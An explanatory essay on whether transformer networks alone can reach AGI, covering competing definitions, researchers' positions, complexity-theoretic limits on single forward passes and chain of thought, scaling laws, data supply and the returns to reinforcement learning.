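# Can transformers alone reach AGI? The arguments, and the evidence from AI-written compilers

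## What does the claim that transformers are not enough say?

Many AI researchers think the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all leading AI systems, will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), no matter how large the networks get or how much more training they receive. AGI is roughly a machine with the range of abilities of a capable person. Others, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, expect the current line of development to produce AGI soon. People on this side point to projects such as the C compiler that sixteen copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in February 2026.

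The insufficiency view is that AGI needs a different architecture or a method of learning that transformers lack. The sufficiency view is that transformers, with present kinds of training and deployment, can reach AGI. Much of the public argument is between people who mean different things by "transformer" and "AGI". A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run, and writing one is hard even for an experienced team. Whether an AI-written compiler counts against the insufficiency view depends on what exactly its supporters claim.

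### How a transformer produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model. The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers, one after another. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 layers.

Each layer begins with attention, which lets every position in the text draw on the positions before it. From the vector at each position the layer computes three shorter vectors, which engineers call the query, the key and the value. To update position i, the layer multiplies the query at i with the key at each position j up to and including i, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

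weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of a key and the sum runs over all positions m up to i. The layer then mixes the value vectors in these proportions and adds the result to the vector at i. This lets the position of "it" take in information from the position of "dog" in the sentence "The dog barked because it was hungry". Each layer runs many such attention operations in parallel. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, and the next layer repeats these steps.

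After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run through all the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token. Every token gets the same number of layers, however difficult it is to predict, and the mathematical proofs about what transformers cannot compute start from that fact.

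The network's weights are the numbers that determine all these operations. They are different from the attention weights above, which the network computes afresh for each text. Training sets the network's weights, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token over a very large body of text and code. Its error at each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how to adjust every weight slightly to reduce this error. Pretraining gives the model knowledge and fluency. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and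 programming.

The other two additions don't change the weights. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for later ones, so a 96-layer network that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning runs all its layers a thousand times, and later runs can build on the results of earlier ones. A harness is the ordinary software around the model that provides tools, files, tests and feedback. An agent is a model that runs in a loop inside a harness, so that it can act, see the result and act again.

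### Three meanings of "alone"

"Transformers alone" can mean the bare network in a single forward pass, the network with a chain of thought, or the agent in its harness. Long multiplication shows the difference. A bare network asked for the product of two twenty-digit numbers, leading digit first, has to work out the carries across the whole product in one pass, and it will usually get the answer wrong. With a chain of thought, the same network can write out the partial products row by row, but it has to complete several hundred small steps without a mistake. An agent can get the exact answer by writing and running one line of Python.

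So the claim that transformers cannot multiply long numbers is true of a single pass but not of an agent. Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher and past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), made a similar complaint in Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, an article on IBM's website. She said that some models solve Olympiad problems and still fail at arithmetic that any elementary school student could do. This is a fair complaint about the network alone, but it applies much less to a system with a calculator.

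The critic can reply that Python did the multiplying. That seems right, but it is not a serious objection, since people use calculators too. The objection matters more when the tool supplies the difficult part of the work. So we need to know what the tests and the existing compilers in the harness contributed before crediting the model with the compiler.

Rossi expects AGI, if it comes, to come from combining neural networks with structured reasoning. Her example, as Brodsky reports, is a language model that proposes an answer while a symbolic component checks whether it makes logical sense. An agent that runs its code through a test suite already works somewhat like this. Such agents blur the dispute, because one could agree with Rossi that deep learning alone is not enough and still expect a transformer in a harness to reach AGI.

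### Architecture and training method

Critics who say transformers are not enough often object to the training method rather than the architecture. The architecture is how attention and the model's layers are connected to turn tokens into a probability. The training method determines what values the weights take and when they change.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, objects mainly that transformers cannot learn continually (Fast Company, *The AI industry’s massive bet on transformer models may not be enough*). Unlike humans, they do not update their parameters from new experience in real time, so each new interaction starts from the same baseline. But the attention formula does not require frozen weights. Developers freeze them, and a recurrent network (an older design that reads tokens one at a time into a running memory) would have the same limitation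 if developers froze its weights too. Goertzel may well be right that the solution will come with a new architecture, but his objection as stated is about how the weights change, and a transformer with a workable method of continual learning would meet it.

Conversely, if another architecture reached AGI after pretraining on the same text, the present training method would have led to AGI without the transformer.

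All this assumes that the systems in question are transformers, but developers don't always disclose their architectures. Google is the most open of the three leading American developers. Its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes the models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward blocks, and its model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives a similar description. OpenAI's 2023 technical report called GPT-4 a "Transformer-style" model but withheld its size and further details of its architecture, citing competition and safety. OpenAI described its gpt-oss models, whose weights it released in 2025, as mixture-of-experts transformers. Anthropic does not appear to have published the architecture of Opus 4.6, but its researchers have traced computations inside an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using methods made for transformer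 layers.

The compiler is evidence about what transformers can do only if Opus 4.6 is a transformer. It very likely is, but that is an inference, and a company could add other components to a model without announcing it. If Opus 4.6 turned out to be a hybrid, the compiler would be weaker evidence about attention, but it would still be evidence about what pretraining, RL and a harness can do together.

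### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, only the system's output matters, not its methods or tools, so the agent should be judged together with its harness. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also considered a cruder test, a threshold of $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects that test because the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

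In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzle tests, proposed a different measure of intelligence: how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given what was built into it and how much experience it has had. Of two systems that play chess equally well, the one that needed fewer games to learn is more intelligent. On this view, we can't conclude much from a working compiler without knowing how many compilers the model saw in training. A network that can do every job in the economy after practising each one a million times might still score poorly.

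Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. The group has more than thirty members, including both the critic Gary Marcus and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They score an AI on ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results.

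| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

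The total score roughly doubled between the two models, but the score for memory storage did not change. Memory storage is the ability to learn new information and retain it, such as a colleague's correction last week or the plot of a film. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it perhaps the most significant bottleneck, and warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They acknowledge that equal weighting is one choice among many, and recommend looking at the individual scores before the total. The scores date from October 2025 and describe models that newer ones have replaced, so they are better evidence of which abilities lag than of how large the gap is now.

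A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. An agent that keeps excellent notes, rereads them each morning and outperforms people at most paid work would meet OpenAI's definition. Hendrycks and colleagues would call its notes a "capability contortion", their term for using a strong ability to cover for a missing one, and would probably still withhold the points for memory. They suggest adding a module such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an existing network, which would keep adjusting as experience comes in. They do not conclude that the transformer must be replaced.

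### The two arguments

No single author states the case for insufficiency in quite this form, but most versions of it fit the following.

1. General intelligence requires, among other things, the ability to learn lasting new skills from experience and to cope with problems unlike any met before.
2. A transformer with present training lacks these abilities in full, because its weights stay fixed in use and its skill comes from patterns in its training data.
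3. More parameters, data and computing power improve what training measures, which is the prediction of text and the score on checkable tasks, and leave those deficits in place.
4. Chains of thought and harnesses work around the deficits without removing them, and the workarounds break down as tasks get longer or less familiar.
5. So AGI needs a different architecture, or a method of learning that transformers lack.

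Critics differ over what transformers lack. According to the news site The Decoder, the AAAI's panel on the future of AI research named long-term planning, continual learning, structured episodic memory and causal reasoning. Marcus has pressed the claim about scale hardest. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) repeats his 2022 argument that the measures that improve with scale concern word prediction, which is not the same as the comprehension AGI would need.

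The compiler bears most directly on the claim that workarounds break down. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that relying on long contexts is inefficient and ultimately fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A large software project is such a task. If agents can finish one by leaving files and tests for each other, that would count against the prediction, at least for software. It would not count against the claim about lasting skills, because the model's weights don't change during the project.

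The argument for sufficiency runs like this.

1. A system is an AGI in virtue of what it can do, with whatever written reasoning, notes and tools it uses.
2. No proof shows that a transformer with a chain of thought and an outside memory is incapable of any task that people can do.
3. Performance has kept rising with scale and with RL, including on tasks that critics had expected to stay out of reach.
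4. The gaps that remain are of the same kind as the ones that earlier rounds of training and engineering closed.
5. So transformers, with present kinds of training and deployment, can reach AGI.

The view that transformers are sufficient extrapolates from past progress by assuming that the remaining gaps are like the old ones. The scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute) do not guarantee this. Marcus calls them observations that might not hold forever, and Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, said in late 2024 that they are not physical laws. Fast Company notes that the laboratories have continued to see gains from more compute and data, but at rising cost. Transformers could therefore be sufficient in principle and still not reach AGI because nobody will pay for the remaining improvements.

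The two arguments start from different premises about what "general intelligence" means. If it requires lasting change inside the network, an agent with frozen weights can't qualify no matter what it does, whereas frozen weights don't matter in themselves if only performance counts. A critic who wants an empirical dispute has to say which tasks such an agent will fail at.

### Who holds which view

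Few of the well-known critics deny outright that a transformer could be the core of an AGI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) (Fortune, 2025). That wording leaves room for LLMs as part of the solution, though elsewhere he has called them a dead end. His alternative is to have networks learn a model of the world by predicting abstract representations of what comes next, instead of tokens or pixels. But Meta's V-JEPA models, which follow his proposal, are themselves built from transformer layers, so his objection is mainly to what the network learns to predict.

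Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, says pure scaling is not enough, though he allows that "scaling may be part of the solution". Some of his evidence is out of date, because the mistakes he listed in February 2025 came from systems such as Grok 3, which xAI has long since replaced. His point about what the scaling laws measure does not depend on those mistakes.

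Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, objects to how language models are trained. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate what people say, whereas intelligence comes from acting, seeing what happens and continuing to learn from it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, complains that the rush to scale left the field with "more companies than ideas". *The Post-Transformer Era*, a newsletter essay, presents his remarks as a judgement on the current architecture, though the words it quotes are about everyone doing the same thing and do not mention transformers. Goertzel thinks AGI could emerge within a few years, but that the industry is wasting resources on "copying GPT". In *Ben Goertzel on Generative AI vs. AGI*, an episode of the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he doubts that language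 models will themselves become AGIs but regards the work on them as useful for reaching AGI.

On the other side, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told students in February 2026 that those then in their second year would graduate into a world with AGI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). He answered LeCun directly at another Stanford event that year, saying that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided to me". The Decoder reports that he cited as evidence an OpenAI model that had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has made similar remarks, and had said by early 2025 that AGI "could come as early as 2026", which is an earliest date rather than a forecast. Both men run companies that raise money on such expectations, which is a reason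 to give the models' results more weight than the men's confidence.

Altman has also said he bets there is another architecture to find that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, reads this as a retreat. That seems too strong, because someone can expect a better architecture to be found and still think transformers will reach AGI.

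### The AAAI survey

The figure that critics cite most often comes from the survey that accompanied the panel's March 2025 report, in which 76% of respondents called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. AAAI (2025) reports 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students and just over half in North America. Academia was the main affiliation of 67% and a corporate research environment that of 19%, so the people who build the largest models were at most a minority of respondents.

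The question's wording limits what the survey shows more than its sample does. "Current AI approaches" covers every method in use, and "scaling up" excludes new ideas of any kind. Someone who thinks AGI needs a transformer with continual learning added would answer "unlikely", and so would someone who thinks neural networks are a mistake. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* recast the question as one about scaling up large language models, which is narrower. The 76% is good evidence that most of these researchers expected something new to be necessary, but it doesn't show how many expected the transformer to be replaced.

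The 76% may also be based on fewer people than it seems, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on embodied AI, and 36% those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people.

In the reasoning chapter, AAAI reports one result that comes closer to a claim about method. Of those who answered, 61.8% put the minimum share of symbolic techniques (explicit rules and logic, as opposed to learned weights) needed for human-level reasoning at half or more. This is strong evidence that most of them thought a neural network alone would not be enough. It is weaker evidence that they doubted agents, because the question did not specify where the symbolic techniques had to be, and a harness with a compiler, a test suite and a theorem prover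 contains many of them. Respondents also could not take the recent agents into account, because they answered at least eleven months before the AI-written compiler appeared. No later survey seems to have asked a comparable group the same question.

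## Are there computations a transformer cannot perform?

The strongest support for the insufficiency view would be a proof that transformers cannot do something general intelligence requires. Computer scientists have proved limits on transformers, but these mostly concern a single forward pass, and the best-known one depends on an unproven conjecture. Most of the limits disappear when the network can write out intermediate steps.

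### Why one forward pass is limited

A layer can use the results of earlier layers but not later ones. In a network with 96 layers, a calculation in which each step needs the previous step's result can therefore run through at most 96 layers. This limit is the same for a text of ten tokens or a hundred thousand, because the network processes the added positions in parallel.

To work out what this excludes, theorists compare the network with a circuit of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Every gate except NOT can read any number of inputs. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if it can be solved by a series of these circuits, one for each input length n, in which the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n and the longest path from input to output stays within a fixed limit. Roughly, TC0 contains the problems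 that enough processors working in parallel could solve in a fixed number of rounds. It includes counting, addition and multiplication.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that in a single pass, a transformer can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of majority gates can solve in a fixed number of rounds. Attention takes weighted averages, and majority gates can add up n numbers in a fixed number of rounds, so a fixed number of layers also needs only a fixed number of rounds. The main assumption is that every number inside the network has at most a constant times log n bits, where n is the length of the text. That is enough to record a position in the text but not the text itself. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything a computer can assumed infinite precision, which no real network has.

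*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) showed that self-attention cannot model certain periodic patterns or nested structures unless the number of layers or parallel attention operations increases with the input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal list tasks that a single pass cannot solve perfectly if standard conjectures hold. The tasks include solving systems of linear equations, deciding whether a given grammar generates a given sentence, and AI planning. The planning result doesn't confirm the AAAI panel's complaint about long-term planning, because nobody knows a fast exact method for the general planning problem on any computer. Linear equations better illustrate the limits of a single pass, because ordinary software solves them easily.

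The theorem is about exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a network could still do well on short ones. The same limit would apply to any architecture that processes its whole input in a fixed number of parallel rounds, with or without attention.

### Composing permutations of five objects

Suppose five objects stand in a row, A B C D E, and a list of instructions rearranges them. The instruction 2 1 3 5 4 means that the first place receives whatever stood second, the second place whatever stood first, and so on. The task is to give the final order. With three instructions, it goes like this:

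1. 2 1 3 5 4 turns A B C D E into B A C E D.
2. 3 1 2 4 5 turns that into C B A E D.
3. 5 2 3 4 1 turns that into D B A E C.

Someone who writes down the row after each instruction needs only the latest row and the next instruction to work out the next row, however long the list is. A transformer with a chain of thought can do the same, since each row is one small step from the previous one.

In a single pass, a transformer has to work out the final row from the list without writing anything down. Counting how often each instruction occurs isn't enough, because the order matters. Swapping the first two instructions above, for example, gives a different row. The transformer could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which would reduce 1,024 instructions to one in ten rounds. But a million instructions would take twenty rounds, and because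 the number of layers is fixed, a long enough list would need more rounds than the transformer can perform. For up to four objects, there is a method that needs only a fixed number of rounds of counting, but nobody has found one for five.

A theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986 gives reason to think that no transformer can handle every list of permutations of five objects in one pass. The theorem is about NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates read at most two inputs each and whose depth grows in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input. Barrington showed that a very simple circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of permutations of five objects, so that the answer depends on whether applying the whole list returns the objects to their original order. If one pass could handle every such list, everything in NC1 would also be in TC0, and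 the two classes would be the same. Most theorists believe they differ, but no one has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that it is not even known whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a power of n.

One version of the limit needs no conjecture. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each number is stored in a fixed number of bits however long the input is, as on real chips, and that the hardware rounds after every addition. A single pass then falls within AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates, and the permutation task is provably outside AC0. Under these assumptions, a single pass can't even determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

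Experiments on small networks agree with the theory. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so a guess is right 1.7% of the time. They trained some networks without a chain of thought, using the correct running result at every position as a training target. A two-layer network tracked about the first 8 instructions, a four-layer network about 30 and an eight-layer network about 110. Networks trained to write out the running result were always right at every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler before the network answered, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

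### What written steps add

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can overcome the limit on depth by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. The gates of any circuit can be numbered so that each comes after the gates it reads from. The transformer then writes the output of one gate per step, using attention to fetch the two values that the gate needs and the feed-forward network to combine them. A transformer that writes T steps can therefore compute anything a circuit with T gates can, however deep the circuit is.

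How much computational power chain of thought adds depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) covers the longer chains in the table, and Li and colleagues gave a sharper result for very short ones.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the network can solve |
|---|---|
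| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including the permutation task, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. The permutation task fits this description because a row of five objects has only 120 possible orders.

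A logarithmic chain adds so little because there are few possible chains of that length. Ten binary digits, for example, have only 1,024 possible values. A shallow circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one whose digits all match what the network would have written. For longer chains, the number of possibilities grows too fast for this to work.

The positive results use idealised networks. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 construction assumes attention that divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions, and a slightly more general form of normalisation than usual. Li and colleagues allow a different network for every input length. The result doesn't seem to depend on either assumption, because Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that networks with the ordinary softmax attention described in the previous section can simulate any computer if their chains have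 no length limit.

### How long the reasoning has to be

A long chain of thought is slow and expensive, so it matters whether a shorter one would do. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that no single step limit is enough for every problem. For any reasonable step count r(n) of at least n, some problems can be solved with r(n)^1.01 steps but not with r(n). The result holds whether or not TC0 and NC1 differ.

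*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few lower bounds are known on the length of the chain of thought that particular tasks need. The main ones come from *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which proves that multiplication, finding a median, and parity (deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s) all need a chain at least proportional to the input length. But the proof is for networks in which each attention operation picks out a single position. Attention in real models can average over many positions, and some idealised networks of that kind compute parity with no chain. So the result is suggestive about real models but doesn't settle how much they could shorten their reasoning.

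A transformer can also perform more steps in sequence by looping, which means running the same block of layers several times before producing a token. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) combines loops with padding, blank tokens added to the input as extra working space. Padding alone leaves the network within TC0, though it lets an idealised transformer solve every problem in that class. With a number of loops proportional to log n, the padded network can also compose permutations, because it has enough rounds to combine them in pairs. A chain of thought of the same logarithmic length can't do this if the conjecture holds. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites further work in which looped networks can compute whatever a chain of thought computes deterministically in the same number of iterations. If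 the depth of a single pass proved to be a serious obstacle, developers could reduce the problem by reusing existing layers.

### Context windows and files

All these proofs let the chain grow with the input. Real models have a context window, a fixed limit on how much text they can use at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. A method that takes n² steps on an input of n tokens needs a million written steps for an input of 1,000 tokens, about four times as many as would fit.

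Strictly speaking, a model with a fixed window and fixed weights isn't a universal computer, because its window can hold only finitely many texts. A laptop isn't one either, because its memory is finite, but it can still run general software. The more serious problem in practice is that early results drop out of the window while later steps still depend on them.

An agent can get around this by saving its intermediate results in files. In the permutation task, it would read a few hundred instructions, save the current row and its place in the list, clear the window and continue. The window only has to hold a small part of the list at a time, so the list can be as long as the disk allows. Merrill and Sabharwal mention that Dale Schuurmans had already proved a universality result for transformers with an external memory. However, the agent may still save the wrong things or copy them incorrectly,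 and one wrong row makes every later row wrong.

### What training finds

A proof that a transformer can compute something shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The bare network's failures at long multiplication are an example. Multiplication is in TC0, so these proofs don't rule out computing it in a single pass, but Amiri and colleagues report that it is much harder than addition for trained transformers.

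He and colleagues tested this directly by adding a second task to their permutation experiments. Like the first, it has 60 possible answers, but it combines rearrangements of only four objects with a dial that has five positions. A circuit of fixed depth can solve it at every length, but the networks trained without a chain scored only 25% on lists of 128. Counting alone narrows the answer to four possibilities, and guessing among them gives 25%, so the networks had learned the counting but not the rest of the solution.

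Parity shows one reason this happens. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so the network has to be sensitive to every position. Amiri and colleagues cite work by Hahn and Rofin showing that the weights that achieve this lie in very sharp minima, where a small change ruins the result. Training adjusts the weights gradually and rarely reaches such a minimum on long inputs. A chain of thought makes the problem much easier because each step depends on only a few tokens. In Amiri and colleagues' own experiment, with strings of up to 500 digits, networks succeeded when they wrote the running parity after every digit or about every third digit, but not when the chains were much sparser.

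Large models have the same difficulty. He and colleagues gave the permutation task in words to Qwen3 models, open-weight systems from 2025 with up to 32 billion parameters, and included a table showing what each rotation does. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3%, even on lists of four. Lack of depth can't explain this, because a two-layer network trained for the task handled lists of eight. With its full chain of thought, the largest model reached 62% on lists of four and 29% on lists of eight, but no model exceeded 7.5% on longer lists. The models had a method that works at any length but couldn't reliably carry it through a dozen steps. Newer frontier models may do much better.

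### What the proofs imply for each sense of "alone"

If "transformers alone" means a single forward pass, they are very probably insufficient for AGI. A general intelligence should be able to follow a long list of simple instructions, and a single pass can't do that for lists of every length unless a widely held conjecture is false. But hardly anyone who thinks transformers could reach AGI claims that a single pass is enough, and humans also need to work step by step to compose a thousand permutations.

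With a chain of thought, the proofs favour the sufficiency view, but only about what is possible. Each token still comes from one shallow pass, so the model has to write out any long calculation in small steps, which takes time and money. Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that larger models depend on these steps almost as much as smaller ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points in all four models tested, which ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models solved more problems without a chain, but the share of problems that depended on it stayed about the same.

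No known proof shows that a transformer agent with files can compute less than computers in general. This supports the sufficiency view less than it seems to, because a simple programmable machine with enough memory is also universal, and no one expects it to write a compiler unless someone supplies the program. Whether training can supply that program is an empirical question. So is whether the critics are right about lasting skills, because all these theorems cover only what a network can compute once its weights are fixed.

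## Do the returns to larger models run out?

Developers have looked for better weights mainly by training larger networks on more text. Each further gain from this takes much more computation than the last. That doesn't prove that performance has a limit, because small gains in prediction can matter a great deal, and because RL and longer reasoning improve performance in other ways.

### The scaling laws

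In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

L(C) = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

L is the loss, the average of the error −log p over the tokens of a text the model did not see in training. C is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, assuming the developer divides it well between a larger network and more data. C₀ is a constant the researchers estimated from their measurements. The exponent is so small that doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^20, because 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20).

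The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it lets the loss fall towards zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind allowed for this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the estimated loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data. The other two terms are the loss added by a limited network and limited data. A developer who balances N and D can halve the sum of those two terms with about 90 times the compute, which is expensive but far less than a million times.

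The team used its results to train Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla 67.5%.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

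Most tokens are easy to predict, and a few determine whether the text is any good. Suppose a program is 1,000 tokens long and ten of them determine whether it works. If a model raises the probability of each of those ten from 1% to 90%, its loss on each falls by ln 90, or about 4.5. The average loss over the whole program falls by only 0.045, but the model goes from almost never writing the program correctly to doing so about a third of the time.

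The formulas don't show which tokens a model will get better at predicting, so they can't be used to tell which abilities a lower loss will bring. OpenAI's record illustrates this. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the logarithm of the perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which are the models after pretraining. Perplexity is e^L, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, so its logarithm is the loss, L.

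GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of a chain of thought, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that the loss alone gave little indication of which abilities would appear when. He thinks more abilities will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70, but can't say which.

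The whole fall in loss, from 0.99 to 0.76, is only 23%, but with the 2020 exponent it would take about 200 times the compute. This estimate is rough at best, because "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" fitted the exponent to web text and OpenAI measures its loss on code. Still, it shows why the compute needed to halve the loss is a poor measure of the compute needed for progress.

This weakens Marcus's argument that scaling laws concern word prediction and not comprehension. The laws do measure word prediction, but lower loss has repeatedly come with abilities that look like more than that. But this record doesn't guarantee that the supporters are right, because nobody can say at what loss a missing ability would appear, or if it would appear at all.

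### The supply of text

Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply roughly 20 training tokens per weight for a balanced model, so data has to grow with the square root of compute, or tenfold for a hundredfold increase in compute. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032.

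*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the resulting worry as a debate between two invented characters. The Skeptic extrapolates the scaling curves and concludes that training an AI to write a scientific paper reliably would take 10^35 operations, and therefore 100,000 times more data than seemed to be available. By the 20-token rule, 10^35 operations would require nearly 600,000 trillion tokens, which is still about 2,000 times Epoch's estimate of the stock and too large a gap for careful filtering to close.

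The 10^35 figure now looks too high. No developer is known to have come within a factor of a million of it, yet models already produce new mathematics. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula suggests that a shortage of text would raise the loss only slightly. With 300 trillion tokens, the data term is only 0.036, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. But this extrapolates far beyond the models the formula was fitted to, and a critic can reply that the hardest abilities may depend on the last few hundredths of the loss.

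Developers can also make better use of the text they have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public training data from each year between 2019 and 2025 with the public model designs from each of those years. They trained small models on the combinations and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, several million times fewer than a frontier model, and they think the data gains may matter less for large networks, which can learn from poor text without much harm. They also argue that the model improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

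If better data drove most of the gain, a fixed stock of text is a more serious problem, because developers can improve it only so much by filtering. The usual reply is synthetic data, which is text that models write to train other models. This reply is most convincing where a program can check the text, as with worked solutions in mathematics, and remove mistakes that the model would otherwise learn from. Patel and Han note that the laboratories use synthetic data widely, but did not test whether it can extend a body of text without harming performance. There is little public evidence on this at frontier scale.

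### The cost of RL and long reasoning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in a series of essays that the methods that took over from pretraining have worse returns. In pretraining, every token provides information for adjusting the network's weights. In RL on a hard problem, a model may write 30,000 tokens, and the only training signal is whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each attempt yields about 0.08 bits on average. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that RL compute must grow about 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more reasoning. The first increases were cheap because developers started with very little RL, but further increases become unaffordable once RL costs as much as pretraining.

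Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

These are good reasons to doubt that the fast gains of the first reasoning models can continue for the same amount of compute, but they are weaker reasons to expect a ceiling. One bit of information from RL can be more useful than many bits from pretraining, because it indicates whether the whole solution works. Better pretraining also makes RL more efficient, because RL has nothing to reward when a model never solves a problem. Patel's Believer points out that if a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, training can reward that success, and the rate can climb to ten and then ninety in a hundred.

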